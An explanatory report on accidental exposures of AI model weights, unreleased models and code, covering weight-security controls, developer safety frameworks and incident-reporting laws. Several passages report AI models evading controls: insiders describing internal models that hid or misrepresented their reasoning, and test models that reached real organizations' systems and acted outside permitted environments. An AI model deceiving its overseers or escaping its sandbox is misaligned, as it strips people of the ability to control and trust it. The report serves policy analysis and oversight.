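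The ratio for theft of weights is probably above one, because staff and deadlines overlap, but it is hard to justify a figure as high as five from a source map or a website. The ratio should be higher for query access, because the server settings, account lists and keys that failed in public are the same kind of control that keeps outsiders away from a restricted model. Controls of this kind failed to protect one such model in April 2026.

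### The controls around weights

An engineer could publish Claude Code with a command, but getting access to model weights is supposed to take much longer. Anthropic (2026) describes the planned procedure, first published in October 2024, on a web page about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. An engineer who needs to open a file of weights would have to confirm her identity with a physical security device, write down why she needs the file, and wait for another employee to approve the request. She would then get temporary access, with the fewest permissions that let her do the job. If she forgot a step, the system would refuse her request.

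Anthropic planned to give researchers tools for running experiments without opening the weights directly, so most shouldn't need to make such a request. It also planned to place fake weights in its systems as bait, which would set off an alarm if anyone touched them. The company described these plans as non-binding but said many of the measures on its list were already in place.

Limits on outbound data are a defense against someone who has already reached the weights. A company can block all outbound connections from its computing clusters except those it needs, or cap how much data leaves in a day. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had started to cap the rate of outbound data and that access to weights now required two people. By August 2026 it had set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems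 that hold weights or customer data.

Anthropic had planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights in October 2024, but it was still reducing standing access in 2026. Some of the accounts it removed may have given access only to customer data, and a few programs need constant access to the weights because they run the model. Even so, applying a control throughout a fast-growing company seems to take more work than announcing it.

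Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. Encrypting saved copies, as OpenAI does with Astra, makes a stolen disk useless, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights in memory to use them. With confidential computing, the processor keeps that memory encrypted as well. A separate server holds the key and releases it only after the chip proves, with a digital signature, that it is running approved software. Someone with full control of the machine would then find only encrypted data in its memory.

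Anthropic has a project with a similar name, "inference verification", which checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal tampering with a model, but it doesn't hide the weights.

These controls are all much better at stopping unauthorised copying than mistakes by people who are authorised to release a model. The WizardLM team had permission to upload its weights, and no limit on outbound data would have blocked an upload the company had approved in principle.

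### 810 gigabytes and 60 megabytes

The size of a model's weights gives them some protection, because large files take longer to transfer. Developers rarely publish the size of their best closed models, but Llama 3.1 405B can stand in for them. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 810 gigabytes, about 13,500 times the size of the 60-megabyte Claude Code source map. At 100 megabits per second, uploading the map takes about five seconds and uploading the model takes 18 hours. If a company limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the map still gets out unnoticed, but copying the model takes 81 days. A thief could shrink the model to half a byte per weight by storing the weights less precisely, but copying it would still take about 20 days.

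The file size of a large model makes it very unlikely that someone would copy it into a software package or onto a laptop without realising. The file wouldn't fit, the transfer would take hours, and a sudden flow of that much data is easy to detect.

A model's size protects it much less when the weights are already on a storage service that can serve files to the public and only a setting keeps them private. Changing that setting takes no longer for 810 gigabytes than for 60 megabytes, and outsiders can then download the files. A mistake of this kind is one unconfirmed explanation for the early appearance of Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that wants to keep models private needs to keep them off such services or block public access for the whole account rather than folder by folder.

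A model's size offers no protection against mistaken query access. An answer of about a page is roughly 4 kilobytes, so it would take 200 million of them to match the size of the model. A limit on outbound data low enough to stop a few unauthorised users would also stop paying customers, because a chat service has to send answers out. The people who reached o1 before its launch, and those who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's key, received answers through the route the developer had built for sending them.

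### Promises, company reports and outside checks

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
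| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of a model's weights on a small number of closely watched systems, reducing the number of people with access, and adopting confidential computing. RAND's security levels measure resistance to deliberate attack, so they don't directly rate how well a company avoids accidents. Some of the recommended measures also help prevent accidents, because fewer copies and fewer people with access mean fewer chances for someone to put a file in the wrong place.

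Anthropic has its own scale, with names easily confused with RAND's. Its most powerful models have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it describes as strong against most attackers who might try to steal weights. In May 2025 it changed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders under pressure from a state. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so a company that meets ASL-3 doesn't necessarily meet SL3.

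Google DeepMind used RAND's scale more directly in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended a level of security for each of several dangerous capabilities. These recommendations don't show that the company has reached those levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, required stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities, and for the most dangerous ones it required safeguards during development as well.

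Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) contains the most detailed recent plans and lists the company's goals as of 19 October. The main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. The list includes protection for model weights and the training process. By January 2027, the company also wants central records of all its critical development work, which AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models.

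In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that networks isolated from the outside, one of the more drastic protections, were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes mainly tested how much isolation would slow people down, and Anthropic hadn't concentrated on the physical security that a real version would need.

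Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons development. It expects to have met most of these goals by then, but the deadline for the main security goal is several months later. It also warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

The status of each control is easier to compare side by side:

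| Control | Developer | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people needed for access to weights | Anthropic | Self-reported |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default on clusters | Anthropic | Self-reported |
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Anthropic | Self-reported |
| Saved copies of Astra encrypted, with restricted access | OpenAI | Self-reported |
| Models running in isolated environments | Anthropic | Prototype self-reported; wider use promised |
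| Most of a list of security improvements | Anthropic | Promised for July 2027 |
| Security matched to RAND's levels | Google | Recommended in its 2025 framework |

Some of Anthropic's plans are goals rather than promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI governance, distinguishes Anthropic's unilateral commitments from its roadmap goals. The company commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The roadmap lists goals that the company intends to achieve. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that these are "public goals" but not commitments. Anthropic can revise them, although it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to meet it.

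No row in the table is marked "independently checked", and none of the three companies appears to have published an outside test of how it stores weights. Existing outside checks cover other things. METR reviewed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and later agreed to investigate Anthropic's, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. American and British government institutes have tested Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, which may come closer to a test of weight security, depending on how much of the security systems the reviewers see.

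Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. But an outside tester could examine the controls privately and publish only a security level, the date of the test, and what it covered. Outsiders would learn far more from that about how well the weights are protected than they can from leaked source maps.

Publicly reported gaps in developers' internal controls bear much more directly on the protection of internal models than a packaging error does. Anthropic's August Risk Report acknowledges that the company's after-the-fact monitoring doesn't cover all employees or everything they do on sensitive clusters, which the security blogger at rud.is singled out as a real weakness. Two weeks later, Anthropic said it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its best models as agents. Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned Anthropic's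 first count of incidents, complained in a letter from his office on 2 September that the company hadn't told him how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environments over the past year. He was as critical of OpenAI, whose answers, according to his office, revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices".

### Models too dangerous to release

The question has become more pressing because the gap between public and internal models seems to be growing. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). On 24 November, Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates in reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed some of their internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and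 OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

According to these people, the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profits before safety.

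The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say what share of employees agree with them. Worried people are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, more than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and neither company denies, in the replies she quotes, that employees have these doubts. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

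Anthropic's reply is correct about accidental exposure as well as about model behaviour. If a company never releases a model, its controls have to work for as long as the weights exist, through every change of staff, supplier and software. An accidental release of such a model would also do more harm than the early glimpse of GPT-5.5, which was going to become public anyway.

Some people see a compromise in keeping the strongest models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics or business. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers see risks even in testing and using such models internally. The compromise would also put a withheld model behind a public service again. For example, a chemistry product might send its users' questions to such a model and return only approved kinds of answer. Even with the weights in an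 isolated building guarded to RAND's highest level, a customer could reach the unrestricted model if the server didn't check which requests her account was allowed to make.

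## Which accidental exposures must be reported

Most of these exposures became public because an outsider noticed them or the company chose to disclose them. California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to a government, and New York will soon do the same. But these rules mainly concern serious harm and theft, and rarely cover accidental exposures.

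California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply.

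| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger involving weights | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | The same | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration |
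| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | 5 days from awareness |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Further harm needed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accidental release by the developer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned among the triggers |

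Exfiltration means taking the weights from where the developer keeps them. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes its definition of a "critical safety incident" almost word for word from California law. Besides the trigger for weights, it covers death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack by a model that does more than a billion dollars of damage. The remaining trigger is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

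### A leak that becomes an incident months later

Suppose an engineer accidentally makes the storage folder with fern-3's weights public on a Monday, and 40 strangers copy the file before the company closes the folder on Thursday. Nobody has died or been injured, so the company doesn't have to report the leak to California or New York. Eight months later, someone uses a copy to help make a weapon that hurts people. The leak has now resulted in bodily injury, and the company has 15 days to report it to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. An official told about the leak in the first week could at least have warned the people most at risk.

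The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap, because it covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk, and a leak of model weights isn't a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt as a result. A regulator could try to read "results in" as "is likely to result in", but the wording gives little support for that.

The word "unauthorized" is also difficult to apply. A stranger who downloads a file from a public folder hasn't broken in, because the company's own settings allowed the download. A court might still call the download unauthorized because the company never meant to permit it. That argument would be very hard to make for WizardLM-2, since Microsoft published the weights under a licence that let anyone copy them.

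The EU code is stricter because it treats the loss of the weights as serious enough by itself. It defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights "or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model. That definition doesn't quite fit here, because the engineer who opened the folder was authorised and the folder was no longer secure when the strangers took the file. The code's glossary lists "accidental model leakage" under insider threats, which suggests that its drafters saw accidents as a security problem, but the reporting rule doesn't use that phrase.

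How the code relates to the AI Act is also somewhat unclear. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of model weights isn't on that list, and the Act's definitions take priority over the code's. A developer that signed the code has committed to reporting such a theft within five days, but it is less clear that one that didn't sign has to report it if no harm has followed.

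### Four kinds of exposure

A bill in the US Congress would remove the injury condition. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control of such a model, as a critical safety incident. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, it would replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard. The bill isn't law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

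The table assumes a model large enough for the rules to apply, and no injury or other serious harm afterwards.

| Exposure | California and New York | EU code | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published early | No | Probably, if outsiders copied weights meant to stay private; unclear whether an accidental release is exfiltration | Probably, for the same weights; unclear whether downloading a public file is "unauthorized" |
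| Brief query access to an unreleased model | No | Probably not; unclear when improper access is a "serious cybersecurity breach" | Probably not, because users don't reach the weights |
| Harness code | No | Probably not; unclear whether "associated assets" include a harness | No |
| Draft announcements | No | No | No |

These rules were not yet in force in 2024, when WizardLM-2, Llama 3.1 405B and o1 were exposed. New York's law was not in force for any of the exposures so far. California's law was in force when Anthropic exposed the Mythos drafts and Claude Code, and when the Codex menu appeared, but none of those exposures met its definition of a reportable incident.

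Whether a leak must be reported also depends on how much compute was used to train the model. Meta gave the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B as 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. A leak of the model file could therefore be reportable in the EU but fall outside California's law.

The Mythos drafts affected share prices, and a fall across several large companies can easily exceed a billion dollars. But New York doesn't count lost share value as property damage, and a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the same exclusion. The model also hadn't done anything to cause the fall.

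The failures in Irregular's security tests fit a reporting rule best of the eight cases compared earlier. Models gained access to real organizations' systems, and the EU code gives cyberattacks as an example of a serious breach that a developer must report within five days. The companies may have told the AI Office privately long before they told the public. In California, the same events would count as loss of control only if they had caused death or injury.

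An accidental exposure could also break California's requirement that a developer publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, and the definition doesn't mention intent. On a literal reading, OpenAI may have deployed GPT-5.5 by accident when Codex users reached it a day early. But "make available" more naturally suggests a deliberate act, and a one-day gap seems unlikely to lead to a penalty. The question would matter more if customers had used a restricted model for a month.

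Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks, which have to cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer. Publishing such weights by mistake could therefore be a violation even if nobody was hurt, though the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident in that case.

### Personal data and everything else

Anthropic told Axios that the Claude Code exposure had included no sensitive customer data or credentials. Companies usually establish this first, because most breach-notification law protects personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) explicitly covers accidental disclosure. A company normally has 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, even if nobody has been harmed yet, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

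Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included half a million lines of source code, but Anthropic had no three-day deadline to notify an authority. It probably would have had one if the release had included the names and home addresses of 500 European customers. Among the nearly 3,000 items exposed with the Mythos drafts, a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave was the most likely to interest a data protection authority.

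Data breach laws can require companies to notify victims because the victims are identifiable. A company can tell 500 customers to watch for fraud, but it can't identify the people a leaked model might harm, and there could be none or very many. A rule for model exposures therefore can't rely on notifying victims, so someone has to judge how dangerous the exposed material is.

### What legislators asked

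In his letter about the Claude Code exposure, Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic about Claude's capabilities, its risks of malicious use and its vulnerability to further attacks. He also asked why the company had weakened some of its safety rules, and urged it to stop Chinese companies from training their own models on Claude's answers, an issue that has little to do with the exposure. Anthropic had already said publicly that the exposure was caused by a packaging error and involved no security breach. No reply to the letter seems to be public.

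Such letters can lead companies to act. In a separate matter, Gottheimer objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped companies in Project Glasswing from sharing information about security flaws with trusted organizations. Anthropic acted on his concerns, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

The largest group, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote about the security tests. On 10 August, they asked Anthropic and OpenAI to explain how the companies' models had got out (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). They asked OpenAI how it monitors its agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its controls. In their letter to Anthropic, they raised the possibility of negligence and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules (Office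 of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar's office called the reply "insufficient", because Anthropic hadn't released the logs he wanted and hadn't fully answered most of his questions. Individual members of Congress can't compel an answer, so Anthropic could decide how much to disclose. No legislator or regulator appears to have publicly questioned Microsoft about WizardLM-2, or OpenAI about o1 or the Codex menu.

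### Should developers report near misses?

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report each one, but they must update their safety report to the AI Office if near misses materially undermine their case that a model's risks are acceptable. They may also have to include data on near misses when they report a serious incident.

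The events of summer 2026 are the best argument for going further. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An earlier warning from any of Irregular's customers could have led the others to check their test machines sooner.

Reports would also give outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on what a company chooses to announce. Anthropic published its account of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview almost four months after closing the route they used, and OpenAI has never said how many people accessed o1 early. A regulator could use a standard form to ask how long an exposure lasted, how many accounts were involved and what caused it, while the logs still exist.

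But companies don't always learn from hearing about a mistake. Anthropic published its second source map only months after Apple's made the news. A report helps only if someone at each company has the job of reading it and checking the company's own systems.

Reporting also takes time from the people who fix the problems, and the definition of a near miss is broad enough to include almost any wrong setting. Microsoft assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases in a year. If one in 50 involved a near miss, Microsoft alone would send about 50 reports. Most would probably describe something trivial, and officials might overlook a serious one among them.

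Some reports would help attackers. After Anthropic's first repair of its content database, anyone who requested an old version could still read the Mythos announcement. A public notice that evening describing the fault would have shown thousands of people how to get the announcement. Even if such reports were kept confidential, attackers would have reason to steal a collection of them.

Aviation has dealt with similar objections for half a century. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting mistakes. Pilots had reason not to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, has collected the reports since 1976. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can send NASA a short account. NASA's analysts remove the names, pass reports of urgent hazards to people who can fix them, and put the rest in a public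 database. If the pilot reports within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

A reporting scheme for AI could divide the work in the same way. An engineer would send a one-page report to a body with no power to fine the company, and analysts would decide which reports warranted a warning to other developers. They could delay publication until the company had fixed the problem. To limit unimportant reports, the scheme could start with only a few kinds of event: outsiders reaching weights that should be private, outsiders using a restricted model, and test machines having connections they shouldn't have. It could exclude drafts and ordinary source code.

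Parts of this already exist. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymous, combined figures. New York's office can also add reporting requirements, although it isn't clear that these could cover near misses. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with GDPR enforcement, where reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

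Anonymity is much harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so a pilot's account is one of many. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would fall under it. If a notice described a source map in a popular coding agent's npm package, people in the industry would quickly guess the company. An engineer who reported without permission might be just as easy to identify.

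The FAA can also promise pilots most of the protection they want, because it controls the penalty. No AI regulator can promise a company that customers won't leave or investors won't sue. And people don't usually search the aviation database for runways to attack, whereas an unpatched server attracts attackers at once.

Warnings about shared suppliers would avoid some of these problems. A warning to check whether outside testers' machines can reach the internet would give an attacker little information and needn't identify the company that found the fault. The same is true of a warning about a default setting in npm or a content management system, which thousands of other companies use.
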